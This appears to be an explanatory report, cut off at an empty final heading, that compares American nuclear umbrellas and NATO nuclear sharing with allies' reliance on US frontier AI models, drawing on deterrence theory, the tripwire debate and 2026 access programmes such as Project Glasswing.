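# Nuclear umbrellas as a precedent for relying on an ally's advanced AI

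## What a nuclear umbrella is, and what an AI umbrella would be

A nuclear umbrella is a promise by a nuclear-armed state to defend another state against attack, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has made this promise to its closest allies since the 1950s, and nearly all of them have gone without nuclear weapons of their own. In 2026 commentators applied the word "umbrella" to artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, the strongest of them American, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. The newest of these can find and exploit flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids run on. Most states cannot build such a model, so if they want the use of one they have to rely on somebody else's. For America's allies, that usually means relying on the United States.

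### Deterrence, extended deterrence and assurance

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. The Washington think tank Defense Priorities gives the usual definitions of its two kinds. Deterrence by denial persuades the adversary that an attack would fail, for example because the border is fortified. Deterrence by punishment persuades the adversary that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking, for example because a submarine could survive a first strike and then destroy its cities.

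Extended deterrence is deterrence on another state's behalf. Dorondo and Stevenson (2019), in *SMA Quick Concepts Series*, define it as a set of pledges of military protection that one power gives its allies or partners against a common potential aggressor. They note that American pledges have been both nuclear and non-nuclear. The state that gives the pledge is the protector. When the pledge includes nuclear weapons, the arrangement is commonly called a "nuclear umbrella".

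The umbrella also covers some non-nuclear attacks. *Section V Minimum Deterrence Assurance of Allies*, a paper that the Pentagon has released, extends the guarantee of a nuclear response to chemical and biological attacks and to conventional assaults big enough to overwhelm ordinary forces. Conventional assault mattered most in Cold War Europe, because the Soviet army was stronger on the ground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, Washington threatened to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet forces attacked Western Europe. The United States was offering to start a nuclear war over West Germany, with its own cities at risk. Whether anybody should have believed the offer is the oldest problem in the subject.

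The enemy has to believe the threat, or deterrence fails, and the ally has to believe it too, or it will start looking for another way to stay safe. Convincing the ally is called assurance, and it takes different tools from deterring the enemy. The Congressional Research Service cites former US officials who separated the "hardware" of the promise (bombs, aircraft, submarines) from its "software" (public declarations, joint planning, consultation and exercises). Much of what allies have asked for over the decades is software.

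### Who is under the American umbrella

The Congressional Research Service counts more than 30 allies and partners under the American nuclear umbrella. They are the 31 NATO members other than the United States, plus Japan, South Korea and Australia. Britain and France have nuclear arsenals of their own, but the other 32 states have none and rely on American weapons.

Two borderline cases, New Zealand and Taiwan, show that the list depends on policy and can change. New Zealand signed the same 1951 defence pact as Australia, but the United States suspended its commitment to New Zealand in the 1980s after the country changed its policies on nuclear weapons. The United States has a close unofficial relationship with Taiwan, and its 1979 law on Taiwan deliberately leaves open what it would do if China attacked.

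The current state of the promise is less clear than the list suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main statement of its priorities, does not explicitly mention extended deterrence. The analyst Paul van Hooft, in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), reads the same document to mean that the United States will keep providing extended nuclear deterrence to NATO while Europeans take over conventional defence. Creedon, a former Pentagon official, found a brief reference for NATO and very little else, as she reports in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Specialists disagree about whether the promise is in the text, so it is not surprising that Rühle, in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), describes "palpable anxiety" among allies that Washington may withdraw its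 nuclear protection.

### Protection in return for not building

The United States gave these guarantees both to deter the Soviet Union and to keep its own allies from building nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Van Hooft lists West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the states that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s. None of the seven has nuclear weapons today, and six of them are under the US umbrella.

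The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970, allows five members to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members renounce them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to work towards reducing their arsenals. American protection came through a separate bargain made alongside the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, several allies sought additional security assurances from the United States during the negotiations in the 1960s while pledging not to develop nuclear weapons. Van Hooft argues that these assurances made the treaty possible, because European governments with a guarantee were willing to forgo the bomb, which let Washington and Moscow reach an agreement.

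It is unclear how much of the restraint was due to the umbrella. Van Hooft notes that the United States also used coercion and help with civilian nuclear power. ChinaTalk's *Will Everyone Get Nukes* includes the common claim that extended deterrence became America's best non-proliferation tool, on the condition that allies found the umbrella credible. According to the Congressional Research Service, an ally that stops believing in the umbrella can ask for more assurances, build a weapon alone or with others, or pursue latency, which means acquiring the technical means to make a weapon without making one.

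### Two meanings of an AI umbrella

The term "AI umbrella" has no settled definition. In *앤스로픽 미토스, 美 전략자산으로 둔갑하나*, a South Korean news report of June 2026, 권 (Kwon) went from "nuclear umbrella" to "AI umbrella" in a single subheading, using the new term to mean that the right to use the best American models might become a mark of Washington's trust. The term has another possible meaning, which is easily confused with this one.

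The first is access, meaning that the ally uses the leader's models itself. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, a programme of the American AI company Anthropic. It lets selected organisations that meet certain security requirements use Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, for defensive work (Capacity, *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries*, 2026). A telecoms operator, for example, can use the model to find vulnerabilities in its own code and repair them before an attacker finds them. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, the programme had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws by early June 2026. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and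 Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO were among those that gained access.

It matters which model the ally gets. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article that Singapore's Straits Times reprinted in June 2026, illustrates this with an attacker who has version 5 of a model and a defender who has version 4. If version 5 uncovers just one more flaw, the attacker gets in. This is a little too simple, because real networks have other defences. Leicht, more careful in *Import Imperatives*, grants that the balance between attack and defence in AI remains uncertain, but argues that better models help both sides and that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries is therefore accepting a security deficit. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, points out that a state can lose access to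 the best models for its defence while its attackers keep something nearly as good.

The second meaning is protection, in which the leader keeps the model and uses it on the ally's behalf to deter or defeat an attack. No documented case has come to light, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a hostile state plants malicious code in Estonia's power grid. American operators could practise denial by using a model that no Estonian has ever used to find and remove the code before anybody can trigger it. Washington could instead threaten punishment by warning the hostile state that, if the power fails in Tallinn, it will use the same model to attack that state's networks. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) raises a more extreme possibility, that a large lead in AI could allow one power to disarm a nuclear rival without suffering devastating retaliation.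 A protector that could do this would be offering something much stronger than a cyber defence service, but the idea remains a conjecture.

### One without the other

In the example, Estonia has protection without access. A state could also have access without protection, if it used an American model to patch its hospitals' software but the United States had no obligation to help when an attack came anyway.

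Something close to both situations already exists. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays a Financial Times report, names Switzerland, India and New Zealand among the countries whose organisations joined Glasswing in June 2026. None of the three is under the American nuclear umbrella. Germany is, but IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* recounts that it had sought access to Mythos since the model's announcement in April, while Britain was among the few countries that could test it at first. For about two months, Germany had an American nuclear guarantee but no access to the American model it wanted. Britain's position was not secure either. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reported that in late September the White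 House asked companies to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute for early testing, then reversed itself in October.

These cases compare nuclear protection with AI access, so they do not prove that AI protection would be similarly separate from AI access. They do show that Washington and American companies choose AI partners for different reasons than those that produced the old alliances. The American-led declaration on AI supply chains of November 2026 also suggests this. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, alongside allies such as Japan and Australia. According to Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*, some Gulf governments are betting that if they become critical partners to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the United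 States will back their security. Semafor calls the argument untested.

### Who has compared the two

AI is often compared to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that this analogy has become more popular than dozens of others, and most people who use it are thinking of arms races, safety or treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, discusses studies of the NPT, of a failed early American plan for international control, and of Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety. These studies are mainly about rivals. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, briefly asks what would happen if advanced AI spread to non-nuclear allies such as South Korea, but his subject is the stability of deterrence between the great powers.

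Much less has been written about allies. The Economist's article makes the most direct comparison. It notes that the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed cooperation in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology. It also predicts "a hierarchy of access" for AI, in which America would keep the best models for itself, as it did with the F-22 fighter. Allies might get the next best, like the F-35s America sells them, and everybody else a deliberately weakened version. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before Washington's June cut-off, considers whether middle powers should seek "protection" through close access to American or Chinese technology. It concludes that alignment has merit but does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

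These writers, including Kwon, are all discussing access, although Chatham House calls it "protection". The focus on access weakens the comparison, because a nuclear umbrella is almost entirely protection. Apart from the few NATO members that train to deliver American bombs, allies never touch the weapons and are not meant to. Getting a model through Glasswing is more like buying an F-35, or renting one that the owner can ground remotely. Judging from the cases above, the nuclear precedent best fits an AI umbrella that offers protection, which nobody has yet been seen to provide. The precedent is still useful, since in both arrangements the ally must judge whether the United States will come through when needed.

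Allies would also have less to offer in return for an AI umbrella than they had for the nuclear one. Several of them could have built a bomb, so they could offer a promise not to. Few could build a frontier model. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. A promise not to compete would therefore give most allies little bargaining power, because they would be giving up little. The paper expects Washington to ask for other things, such as limits on technology cooperation with China or alignment in government purchasing.

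There are seventy years of evidence on when allies trust a nuclear umbrella and when they build their own weapons, but only a few months of evidence on AI. The main event in those months came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to shut foreigners out of its best models, then lifted the order less than three weeks later. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing about Sweden, describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A government can either adopt foreign systems that another state may withdraw, they say, or hold back and risk falling irreversibly behind. They would rather see mid-sized countries pool their resources and build a frontier model together.

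## Why a promise to defend another country is hard to believe

Few people doubt that a state will retaliate if its own territory is attacked, but they may well ask why it would risk ruin to defend another country. The American economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which set the terms of much of the later debate. He wrote that a threat to defend the homeland is credible even if unstated, but that a government has to work to make its threats credible anywhere else.

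### The protector has less at stake

American promises became harder to believe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Van Hooft reports that European fears grew after 1957, when the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed that the Soviet Union was close to having such missiles. He notes that the United States had less at stake than West Germany or the Soviet Union. A Soviet attack would have threatened West Germany's existence, and the war that followed might have threatened the Soviet Union's, but the United States, an ocean away, could have stayed out and survived. He also cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who argues that extended deterrence requires a state to be willing to start a nuclear exchange, and that two states that deter each other are no longer willing to do so.

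In the best-known expression of this doubt, French president Charles de Gaulle told Kennedy in 1961 that he did not believe the United States would trade New York for Paris. Desmaele and Cooper (2026) argue in *A hole in the nuclear umbrella* that relying on France or Britain instead would not remove the difficulty, since it is no easier to imagine them trading Paris or London for Tallinn.

Schelling had a partial answer. He argued that a protector can deter an attack even if it is unwilling to start a nuclear war on purpose. It only has to be willing to take steps, such as sending troops into a fight, after which neither side fully controls what happens. The attacker then has to fear an accident or a panicked decision as well as a deliberate strike, and that fear can be enough to keep it from attacking.

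Washington did not leave it at that. Van Hooft describes three things it did to make the promise more believable:

- It put thousands of its own personnel on allied territory, so that any large attack would involve Americans from the start.
- It built up conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons, which gave a president choices between "surrender or suicide".
- It tried to make the United States itself less vulnerable, with missile defences and with plans to destroy enemy weapons before anybody could launch them.

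The last of these has a drawback, because Russia or China will build more weapons if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. It is also unclear how much it protects allies. Suh used data on the two superpowers' Cold War alliances to test whether a protector's nuclear advantage over its rival made its allies safer. He found no evidence that a larger advantage meant fewer military disputes aimed at those allies, and the result held across many ways of measuring the nuclear balance.

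### Abandonment and entrapment

An ally also fears that its protector will keep its promise in a way that destroys the ally. Glenn Snyder, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), named the two fears abandonment and entrapment, and argued that relieving one tends to aggravate the other. An ally that ties itself closely to its protector is less likely to face an enemy alone but more likely to end up in a war it did not choose, and keeping its distance reverses those risks.

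During the Cold War, West Germany feared both that the Soviet army would overrun the country if the Americans stayed out of a war, and that much of the fighting would take place on German soil if they came and used nuclear weapons. Van Hooft thinks that if Washington now relies on a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile to reassure its allies, Europeans may again swing between fearing that the Americans will leave and fearing that they will fight a nuclear war confined to Europe.

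Protectors fear entrapment too, so they write treaties that limit their obligations. Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that the United States deliberately put loopholes into its post-war alliance treaties. Some treaties cover only a defined area, and the North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide what help would be appropriate. As an example of a government that found a justification for not honouring its treaty, Reiter and Poast cite France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938. Luebkemeier (2025), in a working paper for the German research institute SWP, prefers the term nuclear "commitment" to "guarantee" because, in his view, a state will always put the defence of its own homeland first.

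Scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. *Dangerous allies* (2025), an article on the risks that great powers pose to small states, notes that some of the most authoritative work describes it as exceedingly rare, while other scholars think that view is exaggerated. If it is rare, one likely reason is that states leave themselves ways out of their commitments. This is limited comfort to an ally, because a clause that lets it stay out of an unwanted war also lets its protector stay out of the ally's war.

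### Five per cent for the enemy, 95 per cent for the ally

The most quoted statement of the problem comes from Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the late 1960s. According to *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016), he said that deterring a Soviet attack took only "5 percent credibility of American retaliation", while reassuring the allies took 95 per cent. The figures were a quip, not a calculation. The two rules below illustrate why deterring an enemy and reassuring an ally might require such different odds that the same promise will be kept. The rules and their numbers are invented for this report and do not come from the literature.

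Take the attacker first. Let G be what it gains if the protector stays out, L what it loses if the protector retaliates, and q its estimate of the chance of retaliation. An attack brings in G with probability 1 − q and costs L with probability q, so on average it is worth (1 − q)G − qL. Attacking is a losing bet whenever

q > G / (G + L).

If an attacker would gain 10 by taking the prize and lose 190 if it suffered nuclear retaliation, the threshold is a 5 per cent chance of retaliation (10/200). Retaliation would be so destructive that a 5 per cent chance of it cancels out a 95 per cent chance of taking the prize.

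Now take an ally that is wondering whether to build its own nuclear weapon. Let c be the chance of a crisis in which it would need defending, and r its trust in the protector, meaning the probability it gives to the protector coming. D is what the ally would lose if abandoned, and e is the share of that loss which its own weapon would prevent. K is the cost of the weapon, and S stands for the penalties, such as sanctions or a rupture with the protector. Building makes sense if

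c(1 − r)De > K + S.

The left side is the average loss that the weapon would prevent. With c = 0.1, D = 1000 and e = 0.8, it equals 80(1 − r). If cost and penalties add up to 30, the ally builds the weapon only if its trust, r, is below 62.5 per cent.

Suppose the enemy and the ally both put the chance of American retaliation at 50 per cent. The enemy doesn't attack, because 50 per cent is ten times its threshold. The ally still starts building its own nuclear weapons. Neither has misjudged the protector, but they have different things to lose, and the ally worries about what happens to it in the half of cases where the United States doesn't retaliate.

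Both thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Who decides | What changes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Starting case (G = 10, L = 190) | Deterred if q is above 5% |
| Attacker | The prize is worth 100 | Deterred if q is above 34% |
| Attacker | Retaliation costs only 40 | Deterred if q is above 20% |
| Ally | Starting case | Builds if r is below 62.5% |
| Ally | A crisis is twice as likely (c = 0.2) | Builds if r is below 81% |
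| Ally | Cost and penalties double to 60 | Builds if r is below 25% |

The last row matters for policy because a protector can keep an ally from building the weapon by being trustworthy or by raising the costs and penalties of building one. In this example, an ally facing costs and penalties of 80 or more would never build, even if it were certain that nobody would defend it.

The ally's rule gives a lower figure than Healey's 95 per cent. To reach 95 with the other numbers unchanged, cost and penalties would have to fall from 30 to 4. Healey was probably describing the level of trust at which allies stop worrying, whereas the rule gives the level at which they act. An ally with 80 per cent trust still worries but is better off without the bomb, so it will press the protector for more troops, more consultation and more public pledges. Luebkemeier argues from NATO's history that a nuclear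 commitment has to be credible to the adversary, tolerable to the state that issues it and reassuring to the partner, and that reconciling the last two can be harder than making the threat credible.

Santoro and Glosserman argue that the ratio no longer holds. They thought that the United States in 2016 had reassured its allies well enough but had let deterrence slip. They had in mind "grey-zone" actions too small to bring a military response, such as China turning sandbars into islands with airfields. They also thought that Russia, China and North Korea cared more about their own neighbourhoods than the United States did. In the terms used here, these states had a large G, which made them harder to deter. That part of the argument holds up well, but the claim that allies felt reassured has not held up. Van Hooft notes that in early 2026 alone, the US administration went to war with Iran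 without notifying allies, threatened to leave NATO, and announced its intention to acquire Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally.

Santoro and Glosserman also quote a Japanese participant at a strategy meeting who had no doubt that the Americans would retaliate for a North Korean attack, but said this would not help him because he would be dead. The ally's rule above includes the loss from abandonment but not the loss an ally suffers even when its protector keeps its word, which in a nuclear war could be nearly as large.

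### Tying hands and sinking costs

A promise to defend an ally is easy to make, so a protector that means it and one that is bluffing will both make it. A signal helps the ally tell them apart only if a bluffer would lose too much by sending it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of sending such a signal.

A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he fails to act. For example, a president who promises on television to defend Estonia and then does nothing will look weak to voters, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. A leader sinks costs by spending money now that he cannot get back, such as by building a base or shipping missiles across an ocean. This shows only that he cared enough to spend the money. It gives him no new reason to fight, because the money is gone whether or not he does.

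In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Tying their hands also raises the risk of war, because a leader who has raised the penalty for retreating may be unable to retreat. Fearon acknowledged that the model's logic does not hold in every real case. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a later paper on the theory, adds that policymakers rarely mention sunk costs when they explain their actions, and that the evidence on whether costly signals work is mixed.

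### Treaties against weapons abroad

An alliance with a nuclear power is mainly a hand-tying signal, because it is public and breaking it is embarrassing. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory is mainly a sunk cost. Fuhrmann and Sechser compared the two in *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014). They used declassified documents and other historical sources to find every publicly known case between 1945 and 2000 in which a state had placed nuclear weapons in another country. Their summary for general readers, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), gives the total as 23. They then tested whether host countries were less likely to be attacked than other countries, and whether having a nuclear-armed ally made a difference by itself.

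Fuhrmann and Sechser found that states with a nuclear-armed ally had a markedly lower risk of attack, and that the effect was much stronger than for ordinary military alliances. Also hosting the ally's nuclear weapons made a statistically negligible further difference. They concluded that the case for keeping American nuclear bombs in Europe was particularly weak.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Governments had good reason to send nuclear weapons to the places in most danger, such as West Germany. If the hosts were more exposed to begin with, the weapons may have helped even though the statistics show no difference. Any benefit would also be hard to detect, because states with nuclear-armed allies were seldom attacked in the first place. And because the study measured only attacks, it bears on the 5 per cent credibility that Healey thought was enough to deter the Soviets,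 but cannot settle whether the weapons helped provide the 95 per cent he thought was needed to reassure allies. Many hosts would say that reassurance was the reason for having them.

An ally can get much of the deterrent benefit of a nuclear protector without hosting any of the protector's weapons.

### Soldiers as a tripwire

Troops abroad can be both kinds of signal. They cost money, and they may also tie the protector's hands, because a government would find it hard to ignore the deaths of its own soldiers. Schelling's example was the garrison in West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, where about 7,000 American and 5,000 allied troops could not have held off the Soviet army. He asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would guarantee that the war did not stop there. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Snyder wrote in 1961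 that its purpose was to involve the nuclear powers by "something stronger than a treaty contract".

Reiter and Poast think that people greatly overrate tripwires, which they define as forces too small to stop or significantly slow an attack. They argue that the deaths of these troops may not produce a demand for war. In October 1941, German attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, yet there was no public outrage and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually brought its forces home, and the public did not punish anybody for the withdrawals.

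These cases show that casualties do not automatically lead to escalation, but they are only loosely comparable to Berlin. Neither Beirut nor Mogadishu involved a long-standing treaty ally under invasion, and the United States was not yet at war in 1941.

The other fault is that the attacker may seize the territory and dig in before reinforcements arrive. The protector would then have to fight a long and bloody war to take it back, which is much less attractive than defending a line that still holds. Reiter and Poast cite a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn, the capitals of Latvia and Estonia, in about 60 hours.

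Their main historical evidence is Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim told him up to 20,000, against a South Korean army that he put at 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950 Kim promised a victory within days, and Stalin agreed. The Americans came anyway and fought for three years, so if the invaders thought a quick victory would keep the Americans out, they were wrong.

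Reiter and Poast say that the withdrawal was not enough by itself to cause the war. Stalin also had other motives, including a wish to keep China from taking over leadership of the communist world. The case shows that he paid close attention to how many American troops were in South Korea. But the United States had no defence treaty with South Korea in 1950, so the small force was not backing up any clear promise. The case is therefore weaker evidence about what a small garrison can do when there is a treaty.

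Reiter and Poast report that the Soviet archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, which suggests the garrison there had no attack to deter. This is a fair correction to Schelling, but Soviet leaders may not have considered invading because they assumed the United States would respond. It is therefore hard to tell from the archives whether the garrison deterred an attack or was unnecessary.

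Survey experiments test the first step of the theory more directly. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, in *The tripwire effect* (2023), asked Americans about imaginary attacks on US troops abroad. Some of the experiments changed a detail in a short story that respondents read, while others varied many features at once to separate the influence of each. The attacks' effect on support for further intervention was "at best, far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), which looks like an earlier draft of the same work, found a modest rise in support for escalation and traced it more to a desire for revenge than to worry about America's reputation.

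Other surveys that Reiter and Poast review give the theory a little more support. Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who threatened an invader and then backed down if they had read that 20 Americans died in the first fighting. But all these surveys asked hypothetical questions, and real casualties come with funerals, television coverage and a president telling the public what to think. Rachel Stein, whose work Reiter and Poast also cite, found that a vengeful public does not demand war by itself and that leaders have to stir it up. A president who wants to fight can use the deaths to win support, but an ally worries about a president who does not want to fight and can probably avoid it. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, disputes this sceptical view, arguing that even a small force does tie the protector's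 hands because nationalism makes its losses hard to ignore.

Former senior policymakers from the Baltic states told Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018, *Rethinking Reassurance*) that they wanted, as reassurance, both Americans with "skin in the game" and advanced weapons that could counter Russian airpower. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg suggested relying more on drones and on ships with air defences. They argued that allies might trust these more because a president would have less reason to pull them out in a crisis. Schelling thought the soldiers' vulnerability made the promise believable, but Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg saw it as a reason to expect the soldiers to leave.

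Their later article, *Trivial Tripwires?*, relied largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. According to Mastro's *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, it compared four kinds of reassurance: tripwires, forces large enough to fight, temporary demonstrations such as exercises, and forces stationed offshore. The experts felt safest with forces large enough to fight, meaning a permanent base or a large ground deployment. Mastro doubts that this holds in Asia. She argues that a force of any size is a tripwire if it is in danger, and that its capability depends on the enemy it faces. Near China, she adds, even a passing exercise can be risky and so can show resolve.

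The Baltic experts, at least, wanted a protector that could stop the attack, not just one that would be angry about it. An ally needs to know whether its protector will come in time, because one that comes too late is not much better than one that stays away.

### Whether a reputation for keeping promises matters

Much of this theory assumes that when a state breaks one promise, others are less likely to believe its next one. American officials have often used that reasoning to justify fighting over places of little value in themselves. Critics think the assumption is mostly wrong.

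In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how governments judged their opponents' threats during the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War. He found that they looked at the opponent's current power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. Press found that Western officials still took him more seriously as the Soviet arsenal grew, whereas a simple theory of reputation predicts that they would have stopped listening to him. Reiter and Poast object on different grounds that leaders and voters may care about their reputation but care more about staying out of a destructive war.

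In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply that Press and others looked for the effects of reputation too late, in crises that had already begun. By then, the attacker has already considered the defender's past and decided that the defender might give way. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked instead at which states were challenged at all, and found a close connection with how those states had behaved in earlier disputes.

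Both sides of this dispute are mainly concerned with enemies, but allies can have their own reasons to remember a broken promise. Leppo surveyed South Koreans for a dissertation at the University of Georgia and found that an unreliable partner reduced their trust in the alliance agreement and made them want less military integration with that partner. Governments may be more forgiving than citizens, but the survey suggests that a protector that breaks a promise could lose some of its allies' trust even if no enemy is tempted to act.

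Press's argument is not much comfort to America's allies either. If credibility depends on present interests, allies should give less weight to America's long record of kept promises and more to changes in its priorities. Van Hooft notes that the Pentagon's 2026 strategy ranks Europe third, behind the Western Hemisphere and the Indo-Pacific.

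## NATO nuclear sharing: weapons hosted by allies, released only by Washington

A few European allies host American nuclear bombs at their air bases and train their own pilots to drop them. NATO calls this nuclear sharing. The hosts hoped to tie the United States more closely to Europe and to gain some influence over what it did there. They got a large role in the preparations, but Washington still decides whether to use the bombs.

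### Where the bombs are

The weapon is the B61, a bomb small enough for a fighter jet to carry. NATO calls jets that can drop either B61s or ordinary bombs dual-capable aircraft. The first American battlefield nuclear weapons arrived in Europe in 1954. William Alberque (2026), a former NATO official, writes in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* that the number peaked at more than 7,000 in 1970, including artillery shells, land mines and torpedoes, and that only air-dropped bombs remain.

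Washington does not publish the number of nuclear bombs it currently keeps in Europe. The usual estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works from budget documents and satellite photographs. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian summary of the group's latest annual count, puts the total at about 100. News.ru's *США могли разместить в Европе около 100 ядерных авиабомб* (2026) relays a breakdown by base and adds that the total could reach about 120 if there are also bombs at Lakenheath in England. The table combines that breakdown with Alberque's list of bases and aircraft.

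| Host | Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft based there for the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Kleine Brogel | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s |
| Germany | Büchel | 10–15 | German Tornados |
| Netherlands | Volkel | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Italy | Ghedi | 10–15 | Italian jets |
| Italy | Aviano | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Turkey | Incirlik | 20–30 | None |
| Britain | Lakenheath | 15–20, if any | American F-15Es and F-35As |

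Lakenheath is the least certain entry, because neither the American nor the British government has confirmed Alberque's claim that the United States moved bombs there in July 2023. Defence24's *F-35A is not enough. Infrastructure as the bottleneck of nuclear sharing* still counts only five host countries, although it reports that 22 of Lakenheath's 33 mothballed shelters had new equipment by February 2025. According to Alberque, Turkey gave up the job of delivering the bombs with its own jets in 1995, so American or other allied jets would have to fly to Incirlik to collect the bombs.

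### From the vault to the aircraft

The bombs lie in vaults in the floors of reinforced aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four, and a bomb can stay in the shelter until the ground crew loads it. According to Defence24, at bases that the host runs, an American unit, usually of 125 to 150 people, has sole custody of the bombs. The host supplies the jets, pilots, weapons crews and security forces. Inspectors regularly check the host's units and suspend any that fail.

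For several years, almost nothing but American guards kept host countries from using the weapons. In 1960 members of the US Congress toured NATO bases and found allied jets on alert, already carrying American nuclear bombs, with very few Americans watching over them. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. These locks, called permissive action links, interrupt a bomb's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. On later versions, too many wrong codes disable the bomb. A host government that overpowered the American guards would therefore have the nuclear material but not a weapon it could use immediately.

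NATO keeps its current release procedure secret. Public descriptions and Cold War practice suggest roughly this order:

1. A NATO commander, or a member government, asks for permission to use a certain number of bombs.
2. The allies discuss the request in the Nuclear Planning Group, NATO's senior body on nuclear matters, and give or withhold political approval.
3. The American president decides. A NATO factsheet of 2022 also requires the British prime minister's authorisation.
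4. The president's order goes down the American chain of command to the custodians, who unlock the bombs and release them to the host's crews.
5. The host's government sends its own pilots on the mission.

The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita reports that dropping a B61 requires both a political decision by NATO and American authorisation, and that the host country has no right to use the bomb on its own.

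The president has a much stronger role than the allies in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. In 1962 the allies accepted guidelines under which the United States would consult them before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed. A president who thought there was no time could order an American submarine to fire without consulting them. Even if every ally voted to use the American bombs in Europe, the president could refuse to release them. NATO says that its members keep political control over all nuclear decision-making in the alliance, but also that the United States has "absolute control and custody" of those bombs. The first claim is true of NATO's policy and the missions NATO flies, but not of the American arsenal.

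NATO could have very little time to release the weapons. Alberque points out that Russia could destroy every NATO dual-capable aircraft and every American nuclear weapon in Europe by hitting seven air bases. To be sure it could use the bombs, NATO would have to disperse them or release them early in a crisis, when governments would be least sure that this was necessary.

### Steadfast Noon and the allies that host nothing

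A jet on a nuclear mission would probably need tankers to refuel it, fighters to escort it and other aircraft to jam enemy radar. Allies that host no American bombs can provide all of these, which NATO calls conventional support for nuclear operations. When NATO had 28 members, the Oxford Research Group counted 15 in a briefing that took part in nuclear sharing in some practical way, about three times the number of hosts.

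The allies rehearse every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon, which a different country hosts each time. The 2026 exercise began in Italy on 13 October with 17 countries taking part, according to Forces News' *Unity and resolve*. NATO said it was about the same size as the previous year's, which involved about 2,000 people and more than 70 aircraft. The scenario is secret, but Antena 3's *NATO începe manevrele nucleare anuale Steadfast Noon în Italia. Participă si România* (2026), relaying the German news agency dpa, reports that military experts think the crews practise moving weapons safely from underground vaults to the aircraft, mounting them, and flying the attack with dummy bombs. Germany sent three Tornados, and Romania sent three F-16s that carry only conventional weapons.

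NATO's annual nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, shows allies and Russia that the crews can carry out a nuclear strike, but not whether an American president would order one.

### What a host gets and does not get

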